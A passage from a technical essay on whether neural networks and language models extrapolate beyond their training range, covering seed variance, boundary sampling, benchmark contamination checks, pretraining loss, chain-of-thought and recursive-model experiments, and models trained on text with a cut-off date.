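| 25% | 0.24 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 29 |

Five successes out of five are also weaker evidence than they look, because if only 55 per cent of runs extrapolated, all five would still succeed about one time in twenty.

Reporting only the best run can hide how often the others fail to extrapolate. In one set of ten runs by Zhou and colleagues, all ten were perfect inside the training range but varied widely outside it, and the paper's main curves show the best of ten. If a quarter of runs extrapolate, the best of ten will look like a success 94 per cent of the time. Such a curve is good evidence that the architecture can extrapolate, but it tells us little about whether another run will.

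Zhou and colleagues separated two effects of the seed by combining three sets of initial weights with five data orders. Results varied greatly with the data order even when the initial weights were the same, although some initial weights did well with almost any order. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order could therefore make the results look more stable than they are.

### Samples from just past the boundary

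A few samples from just past the boundary can be worth more than thousands from inside it, because two rules that nearly agree inside the range may separate quickly beyond it. Aguilar and colleagues prove a counterpart to their limit on what in-range data can decide. Suppose that one of two known functions produced m measurements in a narrow strip beyond the boundary, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. G is the root-mean-square gap between the functions at the sampled points. If both functions are equally likely at the outset, the best possible rule names the right one with probability

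Φ(√m · G / 2σ)

Inside the range, the same expression was only an upper limit, and it contained the in-range gap, which is at most ε. The strip helps if G is larger than ε. Suppose the gap between the functions is at least r·u at a distance u past the boundary, and the samples are spread evenly over a strip of width δ. The average of (r·u)² over the strip is r²δ²/3, so G is at least rδ/√3. This is at least ε whenever

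δ ≥ √3 · ε / r

For ε = 0.01 and r = 0.5, the strip has to be at least 0.035 wide. The condition guarantees a gap between the two functions, but not that a finite number of noisy samples will reveal it. The table shows the chance of success if the gap grows at exactly this rate and the noise is 0.1:

| Width of the strip | Gap G | Samples | Chance of naming the right function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.69 |
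| 0.035 | 0.01 | 1,100 | 0.95 |
| 0.12 | 0.035 | 100 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 10 | over 0.9999 |

At the minimum width, 100 samples from outside the range do no better than the limit on what 100 samples from inside it can achieve. At a width of 1, ten samples are enough, while any rule using samples from inside the range would need at least about 8,300 to be as reliable.

Aguilar and colleagues measured this difference in the earlier experiment on choosing a model for the sine. Testing on samples from past the boundary had identified the right model every time when the strip was as wide as the training range, and they then tried narrower strips. Their formula gave a minimum width of about 0.017, but a strip of 0.02 led to the right choice in only 57 to 69 per cent of trials, below the 81.3 per cent for cross-validation inside the range. With 100 samples, a strip of 0.16 reached 90 per cent and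 one of 0.64 reached 99 per cent. Across 144 combinations of width, sample size and noise, the outcome depended largely on √m · G / σ, and all 71 combinations in which this quantity was at least 6 beat cross-validation.

In the addition example, sums of 36 to 40 digits can serve as the strip. The developers could use them to choose between two position encodings that are equally accurate up to 35 digits. They still need the more distant bins, because the strip cannot distinguish between rules that agree up to 40 digits and differ only on longer sums.

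Adding the 36- to 40-digit sums to the training data would probably improve the model, but it would also extend the training range to 40 digits. A correct 38-digit sum would then be interpolation, and a test of extrapolation would need sums of at least 41 digits. Using the 36- to 40-digit sums only to choose between models keeps the training limit at 35 digits, but it favours models that happen to do well on those sums. The evidence for extrapolation then has to come from sums longer than 40 digits.

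### A final set that guides no choice

The sums of 41 to 100 digits form the final test set. The developers don't use it until they have decided on the architecture, the settings, the number of runs and the checkpoint that will determine the result. Then they score all the saved checkpoints on it at once.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes what happens without this precaution. VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images, had official training and test sets but no validation set, so many researchers tuned their methods on the test set. Tuning and the choice of when to stop training greatly affected accuracy on yes/no and number questions, so the published scores were too high. The risk is greater than with an ordinary random split, because the settings that suit a test outside the training range may differ greatly from those that suit the training data.

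Using a second set from outside the training range for development avoids this, but success on that set may not carry over to the final one. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022) reports that one model beat the best existing models in one group of unseen environments but did worse than them in another. *The Devil is in the Detail* suggests making the final set harder than the development set, as the addition example does by using longer numbers.

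Researchers disagree about whether to choose models by their accuracy inside or outside the training range. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts in real-world data, reports that outside-range validation worked as well as in-range validation or better, but cites work by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that found the opposite. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), models chosen by in-range accuracy fell an average of 9.26 points short of the best available choice, and those chosen by outside-range accuracy fell 9.97 points short. That difference is small, and the outside-range validation set contained only one combination of features. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses in-range validation to avoid leaking test information, but does not claim it is the only right method. Either method is defensible if researchers don't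 use the final test set to choose the model.

### Three invented results for the addition model

All the figures below are invented. In each case the developers did eleven training runs, and the loss dropped suddenly in every one. A reference model trained on sums of up to 100 digits got over 95 per cent of the answers right in every bin.

In this invented result, the runs improved only inside the range. The figures are averages over the eleven runs, and none of the runs did much better than average on the longer sums:

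| Digits | Exact match before the drop | Exact match just after | Exact match at the end | Correct digits at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31–35 (control) | 2% | 96% | 99% | 99.97% |
| 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 51–70 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 71–100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The drop in loss marked learning within the training range, and the claim of extrapolation fails. Guessing gets about 10 per cent of digits right, so the answers that fail exact match are not nearly correct. If a quarter of runs extrapolated, the chance of eleven failures in a row would be only 4 per cent. A success rate of one in ten remains possible, since the chance of eleven failures would then be 31 per cent.

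Here is an invented result in which accuracy rose at every length, again averaged over the eleven runs:

| Digits | Exact match before the drop | Exact match just after | Exact match at the end | Correct digits at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31–35 (control) | 2% | 96% | 99% | 99.97% |
| 41–50 | 0% | 93% | 98% | 99.96% |
| 51–70 | 0% | 88% | 96% | 99.93% |
| 71–100 | 0% | 79% | 93% | 99.91% |

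Suppose also that every run ended above 85 per cent in the last bin. The developers can then say that, with this architecture and data, the drop in loss was accompanied by extrapolation to 100 digits. Eleven successes in eleven runs make a true success rate below about 76 per cent unlikely. These results do not cover 200 digits, unusually long carries or a model trained on different data.

The last invented result splits the runs into two groups. The figures are exact match at the end of training:

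| Digits | Three runs | Other eight runs | Average of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31–35 (control) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 41–50 | 97% | 1% | 27% |
| 51–70 | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| 71–100 | 35% | 0% | 10% |

No run scored close to the 27 per cent average for 41–50 digits. Some networks trained this way can add numbers of up to about 70 digits, but the drop in loss can't be used to tell which ones, because it occurred in all eleven runs. With three successes in eleven, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 61 per cent. Anyone who wants to use one of these networks has to test it individually, and if they pick it by its results on the final set, they should test it again on newly generated sums.

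## What counts as outside the range for a model trained on text

Developers can check the boundary in the addition test because they generated the training problems and can count the digits. Language models learn from billions or trillions of words that other people wrote, and many developers do not disclose which texts they used. Intervals and convex hulls are little help in defining such a model's training range, and knowing that a text is new doesn't help much either.

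### Why new text can still be inside the range

A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed list, which are numbered arbitrarily. Token 501 does not lie between tokens 500 and 502 in any useful sense, so an interval of token numbers cannot define the training range. The convex hull does not give a useful boundary either. If every token has its own coordinate at each position, every new passage lies outside the hull of the training passages, just as every new pair did in the modular sums.

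Almost every long passage is also new as a string. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences. The Pile, a public collection of training text, has 334 billion tokens and so contains at most 334 billion of these sequences. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile for sequences from 500 newer Reddit documents and scientific papers. They found that 5 per cent of the two-token sequences and 98 per cent of the ten-token sequences were absent, and the longest match was 66 tokens. If "outside" meant "new as a string", predicting an ordinary forum post would count as extrapolation.

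Held-out text can overlap with the training data. Merrill and colleagues checked 500 documents from the Pile's own validation set, cut to 1,000 tokens each. A quarter of them shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4 per cent appeared there in full. A language model's validation loss can therefore include passages that the model has memorised.

A distance between distributions avoids the need to put strings in order. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, use the total variation distance Δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any one set of inputs. They prove that, with high probability,

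test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the data grow

where B is the largest possible loss. If the test inputs never occur in the training distribution, Δ is 1. The right-hand side is then at least 2B, so the bound permits any test loss at all. Nor does Δ show how far outside the range a test lies. If training covers sums of up to 35 digits, tests on 36-digit sums and on 1,000-digit sums both have a Δ of 1.

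### Properties that can define the range

It is more informative to name the property, as with numbers:

| Property | Training text covers | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Length | stories of up to 1,000 words | a story of 5,000 words |
| Reasoning steps | questions that take up to three steps | a question that takes six |
| Symbols | ordinary letters and punctuation | a newly invented character |
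| Combinations | English text about chess, Welsh text about farming | Welsh text about chess |
| Tasks | summaries and translations | setting a crossword |
| Date | text written up to 1930 | the winner of the 1950 World Cup, the design of a transistor |

One test can cross several of these boundaries. A longer problem usually takes more steps, for example, so a failure on it does not show whether length or the number of steps was the difficulty.

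Zhao, Tan and colleagues group the ways a test input can differ from the training text under task, length and format, where a new format means the same question in a different layout. They built an artificial language in which they could control each one. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. If training includes every two-step sequence except the second operation done twice, then doing it twice is a new combination of known parts. The second operation is a new task if training includes only the first.

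A new task is a fair test of extrapolation only if the question explains the task or gives examples. Without either, a model that has never seen the second operation cannot infer what it does, so its failure would not show whether it can extrapolate. Similarly, text up to 1930 does not determine who won a football match in 1950, but it might contain enough physics to design a transistor.

What makes an input new to a model can depend on how the model reads text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that it is hard to find inputs that are certainly outside the distribution of a heavily pretrained model. The paper therefore trains a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain almost no typing errors, and then adds errors to the test stories. The model reads one character at a time, so each misspelt word is a new combination of familiar symbols. With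 ordinary tokens, the misspelling would also split the word into different pieces. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) similarly notes that combinations in general have a clear mathematical definition but are hard to identify in experiments.

### Checking a test against the corpus

If the corpus is available, developers can search it for the test questions. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a typical check. The developers convert a benchmark's text to lower case, remove common words and list every run of 13 tokens in what remains. They discard runs from standard exam instructions and runs that also occur in the benchmark's training questions, then search the corpus for the rest.

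The method in *Infini-gram mini* (2025) gives each test item a score instead:

overlap = number of the item's 50-character strings found in the corpus / number of such strings in the item

An item counts as clean if its overlap with the training text is below 20 per cent, suspicious from 20 to 80 per cent, and dirty from 80 per cent. Shorter strings catch more copies with small changes, but they also match harmless stock phrases. *K2-Horizon* (2026) therefore used runs of eight tokens instead of the default five to search for questions, and gave rare runs more weight. In *WinoWhat* (2025), a program finds the longest run that a test sentence shares with the corpus, and a language model then checks whether the surrounding text contains the whole sentence. This catches copies with extra characters, such as line breaks.

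String searches miss paraphrases. "Ana has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?" has the same solution as "After handing out five of her dozen apples, how many does Ana still have?", but the longest run of words they share is "how many". *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its check will not find paraphrased or translated questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic examples can also remain after the exact questions are removed.

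Training data can contain close equivalents of many test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. They converted 260 gigabytes of text and the test questions into vectors that are close together when the meanings are similar, then had another language model judge the closest pairs. They counted a pair as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, had such a duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

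No single standard method would have removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates found. All the methods together would have removed 10.9 per cent for CodeForces and 0.6 per cent for MBPP. These rates may be low partly because Olmo's developers had already run a check of this kind on their data. The counts of affected problems are still lower bounds, since the search covered only 1 per cent of the pretraining text and the judge missed some pairs.

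Duplicates can also raise scores on questions they do not match. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates hardly changed accuracy. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they had estimated for real data, 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. The gain did not extend to a related benchmark, but Olmo 3 scored near chance there, so this is weak evidence that the model learned nothing broader.

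A low overlap score makes it less likely that the model copied an answer, but it does not show that the test falls outside the training range. The unseen MuSR questions, for example, had no duplicates in the further training data, but they were new examples of a kind of puzzle the model had just been trained on.

### Disputes about words and disputes about predictions

Sceptics and defenders of text models often have different ideas of the range. Some sceptics argue that any training set covers a limited zone, that today's networks fail outside it, and that more data only widens the zone. They predict that a model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier would never produce a working transistor design, even with the correct physical constants and far more computing power than the inventors had in 1947. They accept that the task is possible in principle, since Schrödinger's equation and a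 proposal for a field-effect transistor both date from 1926.

One reply is that pretraining can teach good assumptions. People recognise part of a sine curve because they have seen sine curves before, and a model could learn to do the same from data. Another reply is that extrapolation is a procedure that takes partial data and returns a continuation, so if a computer can carry it out, some network can implement it. Like the universal approximation theorem, this does not show that training will find that network.

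Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, argues that common networks generalise well within a "training space", a cloud of points around the training examples, and poorly outside it. He describes a simple network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers using only even examples. It copies new even numbers correctly but turns 1111 into 1110. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so the network learned to output 0 there. Each output unit has its own weights, so what the network learned about the other digits does not carry over to the last one.

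Whether this test is outside the range depends on how the input is written. The training examples include 0010 and 0100, which are 2 and 4 in binary. 0011, or 3, lies between them on the number line, but the network gets it wrong because none of the training examples end in 1. Marcus acknowledges that success depends heavily on how the problem is represented.

He proposes combining learning with operations on variables, like those in an ordinary computer program, which can compute y = x + 2 for numbers it has never processed. His examples of failures on text are from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. When told that two of six frogs had left a log and three had joined, it answered that there were seventeen. Its mistakes are poor evidence about current models, but the copying example remains useful because it shows a cause of failure.

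Part of this disagreement is about words. Suppose a model continues a sine curve correctly from 20 points in its prompt. A defender can call this extrapolation because the answer lies beyond those points, while a sceptic can call it interpolation because the pretraining data contained many sine curves. Both accept the result and expect the model to succeed on the next sine curve, so they differ only over whether the range refers to the prompt or to the corpus. The claim that more data merely widens the zone in which a model interpolates can become true by definition if its supporters treat every success as proof that the zone was wider than they had thought.

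A dispute is about predictions only if both sides accept the same boundary and expect different results beyond it. For example, developers could add more arithmetic to the training data, using numbers of up to 35 digits and none longer, then test the model on 100-digit sums. A sceptic should expect the extra data not to help, while someone who thinks that pretraining teaches general procedures should expect that it might.

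The transistor forecast also concerns an observable result, but either outcome could be hard to interpret. If the corpus contains the 1926 proposal, the model could produce a correct design by recalling it. If the model fails, it could be because there was too little text from before 1930 to train a capable model.

### What a fall in pretraining loss can mean

None of these arguments depends on the loss curve, which is an especially crude measure for text. Pretraining loss is the average over all tokens of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A rare skill hardly changes this average, as in the earlier example of one word in 1,000. If a new skill lowers the loss on one token in 10,000 by 3 nats, as when p rises from 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, the average falls by only 0.0003 nats.

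A change in formatting can have a much larger effect on the average loss. Suppose the average loss is 2.5 nats per token, and the developers add a completely predictable marker after every 100 tokens. Once the model learns to predict the marker, the total loss over 101 tokens is still 250 nats, so the average falls to 2.475. This drop of 0.025 is about 80 times as large as the one from the new skill.

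A drop of 0.1 nats in average loss requires an improvement of 3 nats on one token in 30, or a smaller improvement on more tokens. So a visible drop in a language model's loss is more likely to come from something common, such as formatting or grammar, than from a rare ability such as long addition.

Sudden improvements on single tokens seem to be common. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual tokens while training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a token typically stayed flat, fell within a short part of the run, then levelled off. In the examples they compared across random seeds, the loss on the same token fell at a similar time in each run.

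The average loss was smooth because the loss on different tokens fell at different times. Suppose each token's loss falls by 2 nats in a single step, and that these falls are evenly spread over training, with a thousandth of the tokens affected every 1,000 steps. The average then declines in a straight line, by 0.002 nats per 1,000 steps. It would drop abruptly by 0.2 nats only if the loss on a tenth of the tokens fell at once. The measured tokens were validation tokens, so even a steep fall in the loss on one of them is evidence of learning inside the range.

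Not every token follows this pattern. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) compared models of different sizes and found that loss on some tokens fell in one transition, while loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. It also warns that noise could explain some of the sharp transitions, since there were no runs with different seeds at each size to check this.

The average loss over a single text can also hide a wrong prediction, even of the token that gives the answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that the model still gets wrong.

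### Whether pretraining loss predicts results on other data

Developers nevertheless use pretraining loss to predict how models will do on other data, and in some conditions it works well. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 checkpoints. For models with the same pretraining data, the results followed the formula

test loss ≈ K·(validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

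Here E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially, but changing the model's size or the optimiser's settings made little or no difference. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, had only a slight effect.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested on standard benchmarks and note that they lacked paired data sets from inside and outside the training distribution, so their curves are not evidence about performance beyond a stated range. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), which introduced the formula, concludes that training data should include the domains that matter in the test. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports a single curve across model sizes and several ways of expanding the training data.

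Individual tasks are less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Performance on the others was noisy, showed no trend, got worse or jumped. On one question-answering task, calculating the validation loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two pretraining corpora looked better.

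Two of the same researchers later relied on a form of the optimistic view. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same abilities, citing Mayilvahanan and colleagues. This is compatible with the earlier result, because equal loss can mean equal ability even if ability does not improve smoothly. For example, every model might fail a task until its loss reaches 2.3 and succeed from then on. Someone could then predict the result for a model with a loss of 2.3 by testing another model with the same loss, but not by testing models with higher losses.

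If a language model's abilities depend only on its loss and training data, a model whose loss has just dropped should have the same abilities as other models with the same loss and training data. That would show how it performs outside a stated range only if someone had already tested one of those models there.

A lower pretraining loss also does not guarantee better performance after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models with a lower pretraining loss sometimes did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, much as Yano and colleagues found with decayed learning rates. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites earlier studies of models trained on chemical formulas in which pretraining helped little on later tasks or made results worse.

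In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. The ordinary validation loss shifted sharply at the switch, so its earlier relationship with benchmark scores no longer held. The loss on a specially written set of texts kept a consistent relationship with the scores throughout. Sun and colleagues call these texts out-of-distribution, but they used language models to write them from web pages and from concepts in the benchmark questions. Loss on these texts may track familiar abilities better, but the paper states no property that places them outside the training range.

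## How text models perform beyond their training text

Researchers who generate all of a model's training text know exactly which test inputs are new to it, but the models they train this way are small. Larger models trained only on text from before a certain year have a training range that ends at a known date, as long as no later text slipped into the data. The most capable systems are the hardest to judge because outsiders don't know what text they were trained on.

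### Written reasoning in an artificial language

Chain of thought is text in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested it in the artificial language described earlier, whose operations shift each letter 13 places in the alphabet or move the first letter to the end. Each problem had a short string and two operations. The model had to write the result of the first operation, then the final answer.

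The models solved every problem whose pair of operations had occurred in training. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, which was to move the first letter twice. The models wrote the correct intermediate string every time, but only 0.01 per cent of their final answers were correct.

The training data made this mistake possible because every training problem that began with moving the first letter went on to shift the alphabet, so a model could fit those problems without using the second instruction. Another model, trained only on the alphabet shift followed by the letter move, was asked to shift HUSP twice. Two shifts of 13 places restore the original letters, so the correct answer is HUSP. The model correctly wrote UHFC after the first shift, but then moved the first letter to the end and answered HFCU.

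Scoring only final answers can also make models appear to extrapolate when they have not. In one test, the researchers trained models on the two operations in one order and tested them on the reverse order. Every final answer was right, but every intermediate string was wrong. The models had applied the operations in the order used in training, which gives the same final answer for these two operations. When the researchers repeated the test with a third operation for which order does matter, accuracy fell to zero.

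Models trained on four-letter strings also solved none of the problems with two, three, five or six letters. One model answered a five-letter problem with four letters. This is a severe test, because nothing in the training data suggested that the length could vary. The addition models discussed earlier trained on sums of many lengths, and some of them could solve longer sums, depending on the seed. Zhao, Tan and colleagues got better results when they grouped strings together in training, which they attribute to the wider range of lengths in the training data.

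After a little further training, the models could perform the missing combinations. Generally, only about 1.5 in every 10,000 examples had to show the new pair of operations. The models apparently needed little more than a sign that the second instruction mattered, although the new pair was then inside the training range.

Accuracy also fell when the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. This is their weakest result, because deleting a letter from a string changes the problem as well as its format.

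Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. Their experiments support the narrower claim that writing out the steps does not help a model when its training data do not determine the next step.

### Problems that repeat one step

Some long problems consist of one short step repeated many times. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add up a sequence of numbers modulo a fixed number. For the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 modulo 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. This is a simple case of state tracking, or keeping a record up to date as new information arrives. Someone following a chess game from a list of moves does the same with the positions of the pieces.

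Researchers compared a six-layer transformer with two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a dense state-space model. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries forward only a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can look back at the whole sequence. The training examples gave either the final total only, all the running totals after the sequence, or each running total next to the number that produced it.

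The table shows accuracy on sequences of 40 numbers, modulo 5, after training on sequences of up to 20 numbers. Accuracy is scaled so that 0 matches random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Final total only | All totals after the sequence | A total next to each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM | 0.84 | about 0 | 1.00 |
| Dense state-space model | 1.00 | about 0 | 1.00 |

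The transformer learned the task inside the training range when it was trained with running totals, so those two scores show a failure to extrapolate. With only the final total, it did not learn the task even inside that range. The researchers tried 324 combinations of modulus, length and training format with the transformer, and all scored below 0.1 at twice the training length.

The recurrent networks' success has a simple explanation. Modulo 5, there are five possible running totals and five possible next numbers, so the network only has to learn 25 cases. A sequence of 40 numbers uses the same 25 cases as a sequence of 20. The dense state-space model needed only 10 training sequences to learn the task up to length 20 when it saw a total next to each number. Ten sequences with an average length of 11 contain about 110 steps, enough to show nearly all of the 25 cases. The transformer needed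 about 2 million sequences in this format and 1,700 when the totals came at the end. (These are best-case figures, since the researchers counted a success if any one of 15 runs learned the task.)

Recurrent networks do not always succeed. When the totals came after the sequence, the networks had to remember all the numbers until then, and their fixed-size summaries were probably too small for this. Results could vary with the training length. For sums modulo 2, an LSTM that learned from final totals scored 1.00 on sequences of 40 numbers after training on sequences of up to 20, but 0.02 on sequences of 60 after training on sequences of up to 30.

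The transformer in this test followed the design of GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position in the text. Training never adjusts the vectors for positions it doesn't reach, so the model's failure at twice the training length is hardly surprising, and it doesn't show that other transformers would fail. Zhou and colleagues used better ways of encoding position, and some of their transformers, trained on sums of up to 40 digits, could solve 100-digit ones.

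#### A sign from inside the range

Ebrahimi and colleagues also looked for a link between extrapolation and the amount of training data a network needs. They compared the data needed to learn each length separately with the data needed to learn all lengths together:

sharing factor = sum of the examples needed for each length alone / examples needed for all lengths at once

A factor well above 1 means that training at one length helps with the others. For addition modulo 5 with running totals at the end, the transformer's factor was 0.28, so one network for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as the combined total for separate networks, one for each length. The networks with high factors were also the ones that succeeded at twice the training length.

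This is a better clue than a drop in loss because it tests whether the network uses one procedure for many lengths. However, finding the smallest sufficient data set takes many training runs. Like a loss curve, the result would also be the same if the correct rule changed beyond the training lengths.

### Recursive models and familiar subproblems

The same idea can work for problems with a less regular structure. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to evaluate nested expressions modulo 10, such as add(square(double(2)), 1). Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is 6 modulo 10, and adding 1 gives 7.

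They compared two ways of writing out this work. In the flat version, the model writes every step into one growing text and can read all of it. In the recursive version, the model opens a new context for each subproblem, solves it there and passes only the answer back, so while it works on square(4), it does not see the rest of the expression. Both versions used the same six-layer transformer and learned from the same worked examples.

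Inside the training range, the difference was small. The recursive model learned from fewer examples, but the flat model caught up once it had enough of them. The researchers then trained both on problems whose full working took up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones:

| Length of the working, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (inside the range) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
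| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

At twice the training length, the flat model did no better than guessing one of ten digits, which would be right about 10 per cent of the time. It also got steadily worse on problems nested more deeply than those in training, while the recursive model stayed accurate.

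The recursive model succeeds because it never has to read a long text. The subproblem square(4) looks the same in a short expression and a long one, so a problem outside the training range breaks up into subproblems inside it. Yang and colleagues prove that if a model gives the right output for every context it saw in training, and its output depends only on the context it can see, then it is also right at every step of a longer problem where the context occurred in training. This guarantee does not cover new subproblems. Accuracy fell most for the longest problems, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

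This method resembles the feature map that placed distant numbers on a circle already covered by the data. Both methods turn extrapolation in one description of the input into interpolation in another, which a person chose. Here, the training examples marked where each subproblem begins and ends, and the surrounding program hid everything else. The model learned to divide new expressions in the same way, but a person had already decided that dividing them would help.

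#### Why seeing more text can hurt

The flat model could have learned the same procedure. Yang and colleagues prove that a slightly larger transformer can identify the part of the text that belongs to the current subproblem and ignore the rest. But the rest of the text also makes shortcuts possible, and a bias toward simple rules can lead the model to learn those instead.

They illustrate this with a rule that accepts strings of zeros followed by equally many ones. If the training data contain every string of up to four symbols, the only accepted strings are 01 and 0011. A rule that just lists those two fits all the data and may be simpler than a rule that counts, but the listing rule wrongly rejects 000111. Choosing the simplest rule that fits can therefore give the wrong rule even when the data inside the training range are complete and free of noise.

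The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data to see whether flat models would use them. In one experiment, a value from deep inside the working always equalled the final answer during training, but not in the test. The flat model was 100 per cent accurate inside the range but 7.0 per cent accurate in the test, where it copied the planted value 92.7 per cent of the time. In another experiment, whether the answer was at an odd or even position in the text revealed what it was during training. The flat model's accuracy fell from 100 to 9.7 per cent, and 90.3 per cent of its test answers followed the shortcut.

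The recursive model scored between 86 and 99.7 per cent on the six tests of this kind, but the comparison was bound to favour it because the researchers had hidden the planted signal from it. The flat model's errors are more useful because they follow the shortcut too closely to be random. They don't prove that a shortcut also caused its failures on long problems. Unfamiliar positions in the text may have contributed to those failures.

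### Whether small models can stand for large ones

Results from a six-layer model trained only on toy problems may be weak evidence about a model trained on trillions of words. The larger model could have learned from other text that lists vary in length and that instructions can come in any order. Cai and colleagues found this kind of transfer on a small scale when training on a related task helped their models add longer numbers.

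Zhao, Tan and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on this objection. They trained models from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, using two designs. The larger models did better inside the range and close to it, but broke down in the same way further out. The researchers also took two pretrained models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion, and trained them further on the artificial language:

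| Test | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of operations seen in training | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Pair that includes an unseen operation | 0% | 0% |
| Two steps, as in training | 100% | 100% |
| One step | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps | 0% | 0.26% |

These results make it unlikely that small size alone explains the failures. They are weaker evidence about the value of broad pretraining. The further training used problems with exactly two steps, which may have taught the models always to take two. The models had to infer the operations from examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could carry out three steps if a prompt explained the operations in English. Zhao, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much their tests differ from the pretraining data of such models, because those data are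 not public.

Yang and colleagues did not test a large model, but they note that many current systems give subproblems a separate context, so their mechanism may matter for large models too.

### Models with a cut-off date

For a model trained on a wide range of text, a cutoff date is a natural boundary for the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion weights trained only on text from before 1931. Researchers could use such a model to test predictions like the one about the transistor. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, lists some of the questions the model's developers propose. One comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Another is whether a model trained on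 text that contains no computer programs can learn to write one. Programming is a good test because anyone can check an answer by running it.

#### Checking for later text

A success would mean little if later text had leaked into the training data. This can happen when an old book has a modern introduction or a catalogue gives the wrong date for a document. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two checks based on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025.

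The first check measures the probability a model assigns to a short description of each event. The models with a cut-off assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of later events. The decline began shortly before or after their cut-off dates, and the probabilities stayed lower from then on. A modern model, whose training text probably covered all the events, served as a comparison.

The second check is to ask the model about each event. A correct answer about an event before the cut-off shows that the model can recall it, but a correct answer about a later event suggests that later text leaked into the training data. Wrong answers are harder to interpret. If a model can recall only a tenth of the events in its training text, its failure to recall later ones is weak evidence that no later text leaked in.

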